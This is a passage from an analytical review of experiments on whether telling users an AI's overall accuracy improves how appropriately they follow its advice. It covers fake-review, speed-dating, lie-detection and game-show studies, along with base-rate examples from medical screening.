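
The formula's weak point is its assumption that the AI's and the user's errors are independent. With an 80% AI and a 70% user, the true chance could be anywhere from 60%, if their errors overlap as little as possible, to 100%, if the AI gets everything right that the user does. Some overlap is likely, because some cases are hard for everyone. Berger and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong and one person was right, a second person working without the AI chose the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. The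 clinical results also suggest overlap, because where they differ from the formula, they are further from 50%, as expected if the AI and the clinicians tended to fail on the same cases.

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) makes the same assumption and considers it most plausible for easy cases, where people's mistakes are mostly occasional slips. The paper also notes that there is no equally simple formula for more than two options, because it then matters which wrong answer each side gives.

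### One figure for different answers, people and cases

The AI's answer itself can also affect how far to trust it. Suppose an AI screens 1,000 people for a disease that 5% of them have. It detects 90% of the people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity):

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Share of these answers that are right |
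|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports disease | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| AI reports no disease | 5 | 855 | 99% |

The AI is right about 900 of the 1,000 people, so its overall accuracy is 90%. But only 45 of its 140 positive findings are right, because healthy people so outnumber sick people that false alarms outnumber correct detections. The share of findings that are right, called the predictive value, is 32% for positive findings and 99% for negative ones. A user who applied the 90% figure to every finding would trust positive findings far too much and negative findings too little. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to the AI's quality, since a program that reported "no disease" for everyone would be 95% accurate.

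von Felten and colleagues give a well-known example from breast cancer screening. If 1% of the women screened have cancer and mammograms have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, only about 7% of the women with a positive result have cancer. Such a test is also about 90% accurate overall. People often find this result surprising, and even physicians have mistaken the sensitivity for the chance that a positive finding is right.

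A positive finding with a 32% chance of being right could still easily justify a second test, because it raises the person's chance of having the disease from 5% to 32%. Whether a second test is justified depends on how much harm a missed disease and a false alarm would each do, and an accuracy figure gives both mistakes equal weight.

Two AI systems can have the same accuracy and still make different kinds of mistakes. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), users judged whether videos showed flowing or stalled blood vessels, with help from AI assistants that were each correct 75% of the time but tuned differently. One version had a high true positive rate, meaning that it caught most of the real stalls, and its typical mistake was to call a flowing vessel stalled. Users were more likely to reject this kind of mistake when they worked with that version. Disclosing only that each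 version was 75% accurate would not have shown users which kind of mistake to expect.

Differences between groups can also disappear in the average. An AI that is right about 90% of men and 75% of women is 87% accurate overall if four fifths of the test cases are men. Von Felten and colleagues describe how this might arise in heart disease. If doctors have underdiagnosed it in women, a model that learns from their records may predict it more accurately in men. A woman who reads "87% accurate" would then overestimate how reliable the advice is for her.

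The same can happen with types of case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares human and AI errors on several datasets and finds that the errors cluster in some of them. In one, Hidden Agenda, human and AI errors barely overlapped. The paper suggests that people should screen for social manipulation there and leave detecting technical threats to the AI. An overall figure for that AI would understate its accuracy on technical threats and overstate it on social manipulation.

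### The figure as a threshold

Defenders of accuracy disclosure can accept all of this and still object to the third step of the argument, because real users also know how sure they are of each answer. They can use the rule from the loan example and switch to the AI's answer only when their confidence in their own is lower than the AI's accuracy percentage. Li and Steyvers give a formal version of this rule. Guo and colleagues note that people may start with a wrong idea of how often the AI is right, and that knowing its accuracy on held-out cases could correct that idea.

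Suppose half of the cases are easy for a user and half are hard. The user gets 95% of the easy cases right and 45% of the hard ones. The AI gets 80% of each kind right.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| AI alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| User's answer on easy cases, AI's on hard ones | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

The combination beats both the user and the AI, although the disclosed figure never changed.

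The kind of case also affects who is likely to be right when the user and the AI disagree. If errors are independent within each kind of case, the AI is still right in 63% of this user's disagreements overall, but in only 17% of those on easy cases and 83% of those on hard ones. A user who follows the rule therefore chooses the answer more likely to be right in both kinds of case. By the measures in the previous section, the rule gives a RAIR of 92% and an RSR of 68%, so the user accepts nearly all the helpful advice and resists most of the harmful advice.

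Lehner and colleagues themselves give an early form of this reply. They return to the aid that is right 70% of the time and the user who is right 60% of the time, but assume that the user can predict, with 70% reliability, whether their own answer would be right. The user works alone when they expect to succeed and otherwise accepts the aid's advice. If deciding between the two takes no time, the final accuracy is 74.2%, better than the aid's 70%.

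The reply is sound, but it implies that the figure is only modestly useful. In the example with easy and hard cases, a user who believes the AI's accuracy is anywhere between 45% and 95% will keep the easy cases and hand over the hard ones. Someone who guesses 60% or 90% therefore makes the same choices as someone who knows it is 80%. Disclosing the figure would help only users whose belief was outside that range, such as those who thought the AI was nearly always right or almost useless. The exact number would be more useful to a user with many degrees of certainty.

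### What the threshold requires

The rule depends on users knowing which cases are hard for them. If they choose at random, their accuracy is 75%, compared with 80% if they always follow the AI. If they recognise easy and hard cases correctly 70% of the time, the rule also gives 80%, so they must do better than that for it to improve on following every recommendation.

People seem to use their confidence in roughly this way. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants rated their confidence in their first answer from 1 to 5. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time at the lowest confidence level and 35.9% of the time at the highest. These figures don't show whether they switched at the right level of confidence, or whether they were unsure in the cases where they were likely to be wrong. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in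 decision making*, participants were only slightly able to tell when their own judgments were right.

The threshold also works best if the AI is about equally accurate on the cases the user finds easy and the ones they find hard. Suppose the AI is right on 98% of the easy cases and 62% of the hard ones, which still averages 80%. A user who applies the 80% threshold keeps their own answers on the easy cases, where they are right 95% of the time, and takes the AI's on the hard ones. Their overall accuracy is then 78.5%, slightly worse than if they had always followed the AI. To avoid this, the user would need to know how the AI's accuracy varies from case to case, which is why some researchers have tested confidence scores for individual cases.

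Even when people and algorithms know how likely they are to be right, combining their predictions may not improve accuracy. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider people and algorithms whose confidence is perfectly calibrated, so that they are right in 85% of the cases where they are 85% sure. They prove that any fixed rule for combining two such predictions into a yes-or-no answer will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same side.

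Their reason is that a user's confidence can stop being accurate once the AI's answer is known. Take 100 cases in which a user is 85% sure and gets 85 right, while the AI gets the same 85 right and five more. They disagree only on those five, where the AI is right. If the AI's overall accuracy is 80%, a user following the threshold rule keeps their own answer in all five cases and is wrong each time.

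The theorem is about what a rule can guarantee, so it doesn't show that the threshold usually fails. Peng and colleagues say that collaboration can work if the two sides' predictions are independent, or if it is known how their errors are correlated. An overall accuracy figure supplies neither condition. They also allow one safe exception, in which one side decides and the other overrides it only when completely certain. The broken leg example comes close to that exception.

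People may also fail to apply the threshold even when they have the information they need. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers. Participants saw the adviser's answer and confidence next to their own. In the second experiment, the researchers also told them how accurate they and the adviser were overall, and how well each one's confidence matched their accuracy.

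Participants relied more on some advisers than on others, which generally improved their results. But they gave their own judgments too much weight, and they did not consistently use what they knew about an adviser in general to adjust their reliance on individual trials. Both errors persisted when participants could see the overall figures. Zonca and colleagues conclude that the main problem was how people combined the information, not a lack of it. Participants had to give a direction rather than choose between two options, so the size of the effect may differ in other tasks. But they still had to go from an overall figure to a single case, which is the step the threshold reply depends on.

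## Does a disclosed figure make people follow right and wrong advice alike?

If a high accuracy figure makes people rely on an AI more without showing them which advice is wrong, they should follow more of both its right and its wrong advice. Lai and Tan (2019) counted the two separately in the fake-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed (*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*), so we can check this directly.

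Lai and Tan used 1,600 reviews of 20 hotels in Chicago. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and the other half were fakes written by paid online workers. They trained a simple text classifier on 80% of the reviews, and it classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. They recruited 80 people for each version of the experiment. Each person judged 20 of those 320 reviews, for five cents a review and two cents more for each right answer.

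| What participants saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The review and the AI's prediction | 61.9% |
| The same, with a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

People working alone did about as well as a coin toss. The prediction raised their accuracy by 10.8 points, and the accuracy statement raised it by another 12.7. The rates at which the last two groups followed the AI were:

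| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 65.1% | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| Prediction and "87%" | 81.1% | 69.8% | 79.6% |

With the accuracy statement, people followed more of both right and wrong advice. Per 100 reviews, they followed about 14 more right predictions (71 instead of 57) and one more wrong one (9 instead of 8). The increase was much larger for right predictions mainly because only 13 of every 100 predictions were wrong.

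### How much of the gain was better judgment?

Rearranging the earlier formula for final accuracy separates the effect of following more from the effect of choosing better:

final accuracy = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)·f + 2a(1 − a)·g

When an AI is right 87% of the time, each extra percentage point in the share of its advice that people follow adds 0.74 points to final accuracy, while each extra point in the gap between the shares of right and wrong advice they follow adds only 0.23.

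| | Without the statement | With the statement | Contribution to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All advice followed (*f*) | 64.4% | 79.6% | 11.2 points |
| Gap between right and wrong (*g*) | 5.1 points | 11.3 points | 1.4 points |

So about 11 of the 12.7 points came from following more advice, and the rest from a wider gap. But these participants did need to rely more on the advice, because even with the statement they rejected 16 of every 87 right predictions.

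The gap was 6 points wider with the statement, which may mean that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, but chance could explain all of the difference. Each group judged only about 200 reviews on which the AI was wrong, and by a rough calculation the difference has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Lai and Tan found that the gap was statistically significant with the statement but not without it, but that doesn't show that the two gaps differ from each other.

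Another group in the same experiment saw the AI's prediction with randomly chosen words highlighted and no accuracy figure. They followed 74.5% of right advice and 65.9% of wrong advice. That gap of 8.6 points is also wider than the gap with the prediction alone. This is a further reason for doubt, because random highlighting contains no information about which predictions are right.

The time people took is also more consistent with deferring to the AI than with checking its advice more closely. Participants who saw the accuracy statement finished in 8.3 minutes on average, the fastest of the nine groups in the main experiment, compared with an average of about 11 minutes across all nine.

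### A false "50%" still increased reliance

Lai and Tan told other groups that the same AI was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even the people told 50% followed its advice more often than people who saw no figure. If they had used the figure to calibrate their reliance, they should have given the advice almost no weight, since a coin toss is also right half the time.

The paper gives the overall rate of following and the final accuracy for each of these groups. Together with the AI's true accuracy of 87%, those two numbers are enough to work out roughly how much right and wrong advice each group followed:

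| Stated accuracy | All advice followed | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 65% | 60% | 61.9% |
| 87% (true) | 79.6% | 81% | 70% | 74.6% |
| 70% | 78.6% | 79% | 75% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 76.9% | 79% | 66% | 72.7% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 76% | 67% | 70.1% |
| 60%, also put as a frequency | 74.3% | 75% | 68% | 69.6% |
| 50%, "correct 5 out of 10 times" | 66.8% | 68% | 57% | 65.1% |

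Showing the true figure increased how often people followed the advice by 15.2 points, and showing a false "50%" increased it by 10.1. About two thirds of the effect came from showing any percentage, and the rest from how high it was. This is the experiment's best evidence that people read an accuracy figure as an endorsement.

The false "50%" also raised final accuracy by 8 points. People gained by following an AI that was much better than they were told, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that they understood the figure.

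The gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice had no clear relation to the stated figure. It was about 5 points with no figure and with "70%", but about 12 with "60%". Nearly all the groups that saw a figure had a wider gap than the group that saw none, so showing one may have slightly improved how well people told right advice from wrong. Any improvement didn't depend on the figure being high or true.

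The last two rows of the table show the results when Lai and Tan added an explanation of the percentage. After reading that the AI was "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed it only slightly more than with no statement, and the difference was not statistically significant. With "60%", the explanation made little difference, and people still followed the AI about 10 points more than with no statement. Some participants may not have realised what "50%" meant in a task with two options until they saw it as a frequency. Lai and Tan tried this wording only with the two lowest figures, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to "correct 87 out of 100 times".

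### When the size of the figure matters

All 1,994 participants in the speed-dating study saw the same predictions, and they responded more to the disclosed accuracy figure itself. Yin and colleagues measured the agreement rate and the switch rate. They calculated the switch rate only from cases where a participant initially disagreed with the prediction.

Participants got no feedback on the first 20 dates. In the paper's charts, the groups' average agreement rates for these dates ranged from about 73% to 89%, and their average switch rates from about 20% to 60%. People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who read 60% or 70%, or who saw no figure. Nearly all the significant differences were between these higher-accuracy groups and the rest. Raising the stated accuracy from 70% to 90% clearly affected how often people followed the model, but raising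 it from 90% to 95% generally did not.

In Yin and colleagues' study, people who saw a low figure followed the advice about as often as people who saw none, unlike Lai and Tan's participants. One possible reason is that the instructions explained that the model had been correct for that percentage of speed daters in a large data set, which resembles the frequency wording that helped in the fake-review experiment. Another is that participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. Neither team tested these explanations against each other.

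The effect was also modest. Stated accuracy accounted for 3.6% of the variation between participants in agreement and 6.1% of the variation in switching. Paying some participants ten cents for every right answer made no detectable difference.

After the first 20 dates, everyone learned how many they had got right and that the model had got 80% right. On the next 20, stated accuracy explained only 0.7% of the variation in agreement with the model and 1.4% of the variation in switching. Average agreement rose in every group, including those that had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate and then learned that it had done worse. People seem to have compared the model's score with their own, since only 68 of the 1,994 had matched or beaten it in the first half.

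Yin and colleagues ran two more experiments to see how far such feedback overrides the disclosure. In one, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60% or 90%. Before feedback, people followed the "90%" model more often. This difference disappeared when they learned that the model had been right on only 55% of the first 20 dates, but remained when they learned that it had been right on all 20. In the other experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was 50% or 90%, and this larger contrast still affected behaviour after participants learned of a 55% result.

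A disclosed figure therefore influences people most when they have little experience of a system. Many real users may be in that position because, like the loan officer, they seldom get prompt feedback.

### What the agreement rate leaves open

Yin and colleagues did not report following separately for right and wrong advice, so their results cannot settle whether reliance became more appropriate. The model was right on 16 of the 20 dates in each half of the main experiment. Suppose a participant would agree with it on 15 dates without a figure, and on 17 after reading "95%". The two extra agreements could have opposite effects:

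| | Right advice followed (of 16) | Wrong advice followed (of 4) | Agreement rate | Right final answers (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 13 | 2 | 75% | 15 |
| Two more right predictions followed | 15 | 2 | 85% | 17 |
| Two more wrong predictions followed | 13 | 4 | 85% | 13 |

Yin and colleagues wanted to measure trust in the model, so it was reasonable to count how often people followed it. Because almost all participants were less accurate than the model, the higher disclosed figures probably led to more right answers on average, even if people switched to its answers indiscriminately.

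*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports a later experiment with the same speed-dating task. Its 1,224 participants were randomly assigned to read that a model was 60% or 90% accurate, and they also saw a confidence score with each prediction. For some participants, the model was right on only 11 of the first 20 dates. That 55% accuracy was hardly higher than the 53.6% for participants' own first answers.

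In Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, people told the model was 90% accurate agreed with it 2.9 percentage points more often than people told it was 60% accurate. When they initially disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 5.5 points more often. Both groups saw identical predictions and confidence scores. The extra agreement would have raised final accuracy by 2.9 points if it was all with right advice, and lowered it by 2.9 points if it was all with wrong advice. If agreement rose by the same amount for right and wrong advice, accuracy rose by only 0.3 points. They did not separate agreement with right advice from agreement with wrong advice, so the actual effect on accuracy is unknown.

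Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment shows that people still use an overall accuracy figure when they have a confidence score for the individual case. Higher confidence scores strengthened participants' belief that the predictions were right, by 7.2 points in the same groups, but had no reliable effect on how often participants followed the predictions. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat accuracy as a fact and confidence as only an estimate. However, each participant saw either mostly high scores or mostly low ones, so the comparison doesn't test whether someone can use differences in confidence to decide which predictions to follow.

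As in the earlier study, feedback influenced people more than the disclosed figure did. After the first 20 dates, some people learned that the model had been right on 95% of them, and others that it had been right on 55%. Over the next 20 dates, this difference affected switching about four times as much as whether the stated accuracy was 90% or 60%. The higher stated figure increased switching mainly among people who had also learned of the 95% result.

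### Performance information when half the advice is wrong

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, distinguished right advice from wrong advice. They asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and to choose which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. Each participant answered some questions alone and some with an AI's recommendation. On some of the questions with a recommendation, participants could choose to watch four short videos about the AI, and on others they had to watch them.

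One video gave the model's accuracy on the type of question at hand, such as telling leopards from jaguars, which ranged from 72% to 93%. The other three covered the training data, the model's design and its output for the particular image. The researchers chose questions on which half the model's recommendations were wrong, so following more of them could not by itself raise people's accuracy.

Across all questions with advice, participants followed 90.5% of right recommendations and 71.3% of wrong ones, so they could tell them apart to some degree. But wrong advice still greatly reduced accuracy. On crowd questions where the AI was wrong, people who didn't see its recommendation answered 71.4% correctly, and people who saw it answered 35.4% correctly.

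Participants who watched the performance video followed significantly more right recommendations, but also significantly more wrong ones when nothing looked amiss. Suresh and colleagues also included wrong recommendations with a visible warning sign, such as a blurry photograph or very low probabilities for both animals. The video did not significantly change how often participants followed these, although they again tended to follow more of them. None of the four kinds of information improved participants' accuracy. Among people who watched the performance video, the stated accuracy did not correlate with how often they followed the model, so the number itself seems to have mattered little.

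The evidence that the accuracy figure made people follow right and wrong advice alike is weaker than it appears. When the videos were optional, people already inclined to trust the AI may have been more or less likely to watch them. When the videos were compulsory, everyone watched all four, so the performance video's effect cannot be separated from that of the others. The fairest comparison is between recommendations alone and recommendations with compulsory videos, because the researchers assigned people to these conditions at random. Overall agreement was 8 points higher with the videos on the crowd task and a statistically insignificant 3.7 points higher on the animal task.

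### Who was misled less

Suresh and colleagues also tested participants' knowledge with 22 questions, half on mathematics and logic and half on machine learning. Groups with different scores did about equally well without advice but responded differently to wrong advice. The 19 people who scored high on both halves resisted it better than every other group except the one with high scores in mathematics and middling scores in machine learning.

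Mathematical skill seemed to matter most once people had information to interpret. Among participants with a middling knowledge of machine learning who saw only the recommendation, those who were good at mathematics did no better than the rest when the advice was wrong. After the compulsory videos, they did significantly better. Among people with similar mathematical skill, those with a middling knowledge of machine learning did not differ significantly from those with a low knowledge of it.

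A similar pattern appeared with the videos about individual predictions, some of which showed that the prediction was very uncertain. After watching them, participants with more knowledge tended to reject more of the wrong recommendations that came with warning signs, while those with less tended to accept more. Few of these differences were statistically significant, and the groups were small. But if the pattern is real, the same disclosure could improve reliance for some users and worsen it for others, and an average across all users would hide the difference.

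Asking users how much they know would be a poor way to tell these groups apart, because more people with low machine-learning scores called themselves experts than people in either higher-scoring group.

### A recent test with an AI lie detector

The studies so far used real prediction models from 2022 or earlier. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (December 2025) reported an experiment with a fictitious AI lie detector. They analysed the answers of 373 people, who each read ten statements about events such as car accidents and missed deadlines at work. For each statement, participants saw the AI's verdict on a slider from certainly a lie to certainly true, then set their own slider. One group was told that the AI was 54% accurate, and the other 89%.

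Participants stayed closer to the more accurate AI's verdicts. On a 100-point slider, they moved its "lie" verdicts towards "true" by an average of 17.0 points, compared with 21.8 for the less accurate AI. They moved its "true" verdicts towards "lie" by 2.7 points, compared with 7.8 for the less accurate AI.

These results agree with the earlier finding that people follow an AI more when they read a higher accuracy figure. But the two AIs did differ in accuracy, so the 89% group also saw better advice. Some participants may have followed it more closely because the verdicts seemed more plausible. This effect was probably small, since people are usually poor at detecting lies, but Yin and colleagues' design rules it out altogether.

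Loconte and colleagues separated "lie" verdicts from "true" ones, but they did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The nearest they came was a measure called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a more truthful score than a randomly chosen lie. A score of 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| | AI alone | Participants with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 54% accurate AI | 0.54 | 0.57 |
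| 89% accurate AI | 0.90 | 0.76 |

With the less accurate AI, the difference was not statistically significant. With the more accurate one, participants clearly made the scores worse, so adjusting right verdicts must have hurt the scores more than adjusting wrong ones helped. AUC can fall even when someone moves the slider without crossing from "true" to "lie", so it doesn't show how many right verdicts participants overturned.

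The title's claim about confident accusations needs some caution for a similar reason. Participants moved further from the AI's verdict when it was more confident, especially when it judged a statement to be a lie. But someone who always answers near the middle of the slider will be further from an extreme verdict than from a hesitant one, so part of the apparent rejection may be a reluctance to give extreme answers.

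The sample may also exaggerate the effect of the disclosure. Loconte and colleagues excluded 52 of the 493 people they recruited for failing to pick the AI's accuracy from six options after the task. Real users may also overlook or forget a disclosed figure.

Many who did remember the figure seem to have given it too little weight. After the task, participants compared their performance with the AI's on a scale from 1 (the AI was better) to 10 (they were better). Those with the 89% accurate AI rated themselves slightly better than the AI, with an average of 5.95. Across the whole experiment, people who rated themselves more highly against the AI tended to move further from its verdicts.

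## What happens when the disclosed figure is lower than users expected?

People who expect an AI to be right most of the time have good reason to rely on it less if they learn that it is right in one case out of five.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 545 Americans and transcripts of a 1950s television game show. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, such as a well-known mountaineer. The real one had to answer questions truthfully, while the other two could lie. Participants read a true statement about the person, then the questions and answers, and picked the contestant they believed. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

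The advice came from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. It had picked the right contestant in 74 of 132 transcripts. The researchers created a weak, a middling and a good adviser by selecting three sets of five transcripts, on which GPT-4 had been right once, twice and three times respectively.

Participants were randomly assigned to one adviser. They first gave their own answers to all five transcripts and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100. They then saw the AI's answer next to their own and chose which to submit, with a $3 bonus if a randomly drawn answer was right. Half the groups were not told the AI's accuracy. The others read that it had been right in, for example, "one of the five sets", or 20%.

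| AI's accuracy | Shown to users? | Switch rate (all cases) | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 30.1% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25.5% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
| 40% | No | 24% | 39.8% | 37.5% | −2.2 |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 41.8% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 25% | 37.4% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 36.2% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

(The changes were calculated from unrounded figures.) These switch rates count all decisions, including those where the participant already agreed with the AI. If participants' errors were unrelated to the AI's, participants would have disagreed with the AI on about two thirds of the transcripts, and the switch rates among disagreements would be about one and a half times as high.

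People who saw no figure switched about equally often with all three advisers, so they seem not to have noticed how accurate their adviser was. Disclosure clearly reduced switching with the weak and middling advisers, but not with the good one. Only three of the six changes in accuracy were statistically significant: the loss with the weak adviser when its accuracy was hidden, and the two gains with the good adviser.

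### A model of expectations

Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute these results to what people expected of the AI. After the task, participants who had seen no figure estimated that the AI had been right on an average of 2.7 to 2.9 of the five transcripts (54% to 58%), with a median of three. A disclosed accuracy of 20% or 40% was therefore lower than most people expected, while 60% was roughly what they already believed.

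Their model compares three numbers: the AI's actual accuracy (*a*), the accuracy the user expects of it (*e*) and the user's confidence in their own answer (*c*). It works like this:

1. If the AI's accuracy is hidden, the user switches when *e* is higher than *c*.
2. If it is disclosed, the user replaces the expectation with the real figure, and switches when *a* is higher than *c*.
3. Disclosure therefore changes a decision only when the user's confidence lies between the expected and the actual accuracy.

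Leaving out ties, there are four possibilities:

| Situation | Accuracy hidden | Accuracy disclosed | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is worse than expected, and *c* lies between | Switch | Keep own answer | Lower |
| AI is better than expected, and *c* lies between | Keep own answer | Switch | Higher |
| *c* is above both | Keep own answer | Keep own answer | None |
| *c* is below both | Switch | Switch | None |

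Suppose a participant expects the AI to be right 60% of the time and then learns that the true figure is 20%. If they are 45% sure of their own answer on a transcript, they would have switched to the AI's answer before the disclosure, but now they keep their own. If they are 80% sure, they keep their own answer either way.

The model can explain why a disclosed figure raises reliance in one experiment, lowers it in another and has no effect in a third. If it is right, researchers should measure users' expectations before showing them a figure, because "80%" could please one user and disappoint another.

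### How well does the model fit?

Some evidence links users' reliance on an AI to how accurate they expect it to be. Among participants who saw no accuracy figure, those who expected more right answers from the AI were more likely to switch to its answer, by about four or five percentage points for each additional right answer expected. Across all groups, participants were about three percentage points less likely to switch for every ten points of confidence in their own answer.

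People might have adjusted their stated expectations to match what they had just done, so Bhattacharya and colleagues asked another 181 people to state their expectations before seeing any advice, with a $1.50 reward for getting it right. Their average was also about three out of five.

However, the averages do not show that the model is correct. Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that the weak and middling advisers were less accurate than people expected, and that their accuracy was also below people's confidence in their own answers. According to the model, reliance should fall only where confidence was also below the expectation. In the group with the weak adviser and no figure, confidence averaged 65% and the expectation averaged 54%, so a participant with average values would never have switched, with or without a figure. The model can explain the result only because confidence varied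 widely from one answer to the next.

Participants who were told the AI's accuracy switched to its answer in 62 of 455 decisions, though they should almost never have done so. Someone who knows that the AI was right on 20% of these transcripts should switch only if they are less than 20% sure of their own answer, and even a blind guess among three contestants has a 33% chance of being right.

With the good adviser, average confidence, average expectation and actual accuracy were all close to 60%, so the model is consistent with no change in the average switch rate. But expectations ranged from zero to five right answers out of five. Among people unsure of their own answers, seeing the figure should have made those who had expected less more likely to switch and those who had expected more less likely to, and the average would not show either effect.

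The model leaves out people's overconfidence in their own answers, which was evident in the same group. These participants were about 60% confident in their first answers but got only about 37% of them right. They would have got 60% right by submitting the AI's answer every time, but they got 46% right with the figure and 48% without it. They learned how accurate the AI was without realizing how much they overestimated themselves.

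In the model, disclosure can never lower a user's expected accuracy, because the model assumes users know how likely their own answers are to be right. If users misjudge this, disclosure can make them less accurate. Suppose a user feels 50% sure of their answers but is right only 35% of the time, and the AI is right 40% of the time. If the user expects the AI to be right 60% of the time, they follow it and get 40% right. After reading the true figure, they keep their own answers because 40% is lower than the 50% they expect from themselves, and they get only 35% right.

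No group used an AI that was more accurate than expected, so the experiment did not test the model's prediction that disclosure raises reliance in that case. Reliance rose in earlier experiments that disclosed figures of 87% to 95%, which would fit the prediction if participants had expected lower figures.

### Less advice, or less wrong advice?

Relying less on a bad adviser is an improvement even if users cut back at random. It shows that they are better at telling right advice from wrong only if they cut back mainly on wrong advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues do not separate switches to right advice from switches to wrong advice, but their totals allow a partial check.

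With three options, a switch to right advice always gains a right answer, but a switch to wrong advice loses one only if the user's first answer was right. Otherwise, the user exchanges one wrong answer for another. With the weak adviser, people who saw no figure switched 98 times and ended with 21 fewer right answers than they started with. Those who saw the figure switched 62 times and ended with two fewer. Given these totals, between 0 and 38 of the first group's switches could have been to right advice, and between 0 and 30 of the second group's. The 36 switches that disclosure seems to have prevented could therefore have been mostly to wrong advice or mostly to right advice.

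Another way to check is to ask what would have happened if disclosure had simply removed the same share of every kind of switch:

| AI's accuracy | Change without the figure | Expected if people only switched less | Actual change with the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4.6 | −2.9 | −0.4 |
| 40% | −2.2 | −1.6 | +2.2 |

Both actual results are better than expected. Switching less often can shrink a loss but not turn it into a gain, so participants may have become a little more selective. By a rough calculation, though, chance could explain either difference on its own.

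The two groups with the weak adviser also differed before either had heard of the AI. The group that would later see the accuracy figure got 25.5% of its first answers right, while the other group got 30.1%. This difference was probably due to chance, but it left the informed group with fewer right answers to lose. Both groups finished at about 25%, so the claim that disclosure protected people from the weak adviser depends on comparing each group with its own starting point.

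In the smaller experiment, people first stated how accurate they expected the AI to be. Those who then learned that it was right on 20% of the transcripts switched less often than those who saw no figure (23% of decisions against 31%), but they lost more accuracy (6.7 points against 4.7). Each group had only 30 people, so the losses are imprecise, but there was no sign that disclosure reduced the loss of accuracy.

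One feature of the main experiment limits how far its results apply to ordinary accuracy figures. The figure was an exact count for the five transcripts on the screen, whereas a developer's figure is an estimate from other cases. An exact count gives users more information. If they know that exactly one of the five answers is right, and are certain that the AI is right about the mountaineer, they can conclude that it is wrong about the other four people.

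Second, the weak adviser's transcripts were harder. Participants' own first answers were right 28% of the time on those transcripts, compared with 41% for the middling adviser's and 37% for the good adviser's. Differences between advisers may therefore reflect the transcripts as well as the quality of the advice. Comparing the hidden and disclosed groups for the same adviser avoids this problem, since both groups read the same transcripts.

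### Why did "50%" once raise reliance?

In Lai and Tan's fake-review experiment, telling participants that the AI was 50% accurate raised their reliance on it. The expectation model can explain this only if many participants had expected the AI to do worse than chance, which seems unlikely.

Two possible reasons why low figures did not raise reliance in the speed-dating study also apply to the game-show study. Participants saw a count as well as a percentage, and they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. They had also rated their confidence in that answer, which gave them something to compare the figure with.

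A score of one out of five is also easy to recognise as low. The two results are compatible if a low figure reduces reliance only when people recognise it as low.

### Stressing errors instead of accuracy

Users may be more disappointed by an error rate of 20% than by an accuracy of 80%, though the two are equivalent. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) compared the two framings with 175 students who played doctors diagnosing a fictitious disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. An invented AI recommended a diagnosis for 60 samples. It was right on 50, and its ten errors were all on samples with the same 40:60 mix. The students then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

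Before starting, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third nothing about accuracy. On the kind of sample that the AI got wrong, they made these errors:

| Information about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |

Because there were only two possible diagnoses, participants who made an error on these samples while the AI was on had followed its wrong advice. On the other samples, where the advice was right, all three groups followed it about 98% to 99% of the time. In this experiment, then, people who saw a figure followed less wrong advice without rejecting noticeably more right advice, as we would expect if disclosure improves appropriate reliance.

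The statistical evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The only significant difference between two groups was between "20% wrong" and no information, in the second half of the assisted phase. According to the paper's abstract, stressing errors worked better than stressing accuracy, but the difference between those two groups was not significant. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song that used a desert survival exercise. People who read either "80% accuracy" or "20% error rate" accepted the AI's recommendations less often than people who read nothing, and the two wordings had about the same effect.

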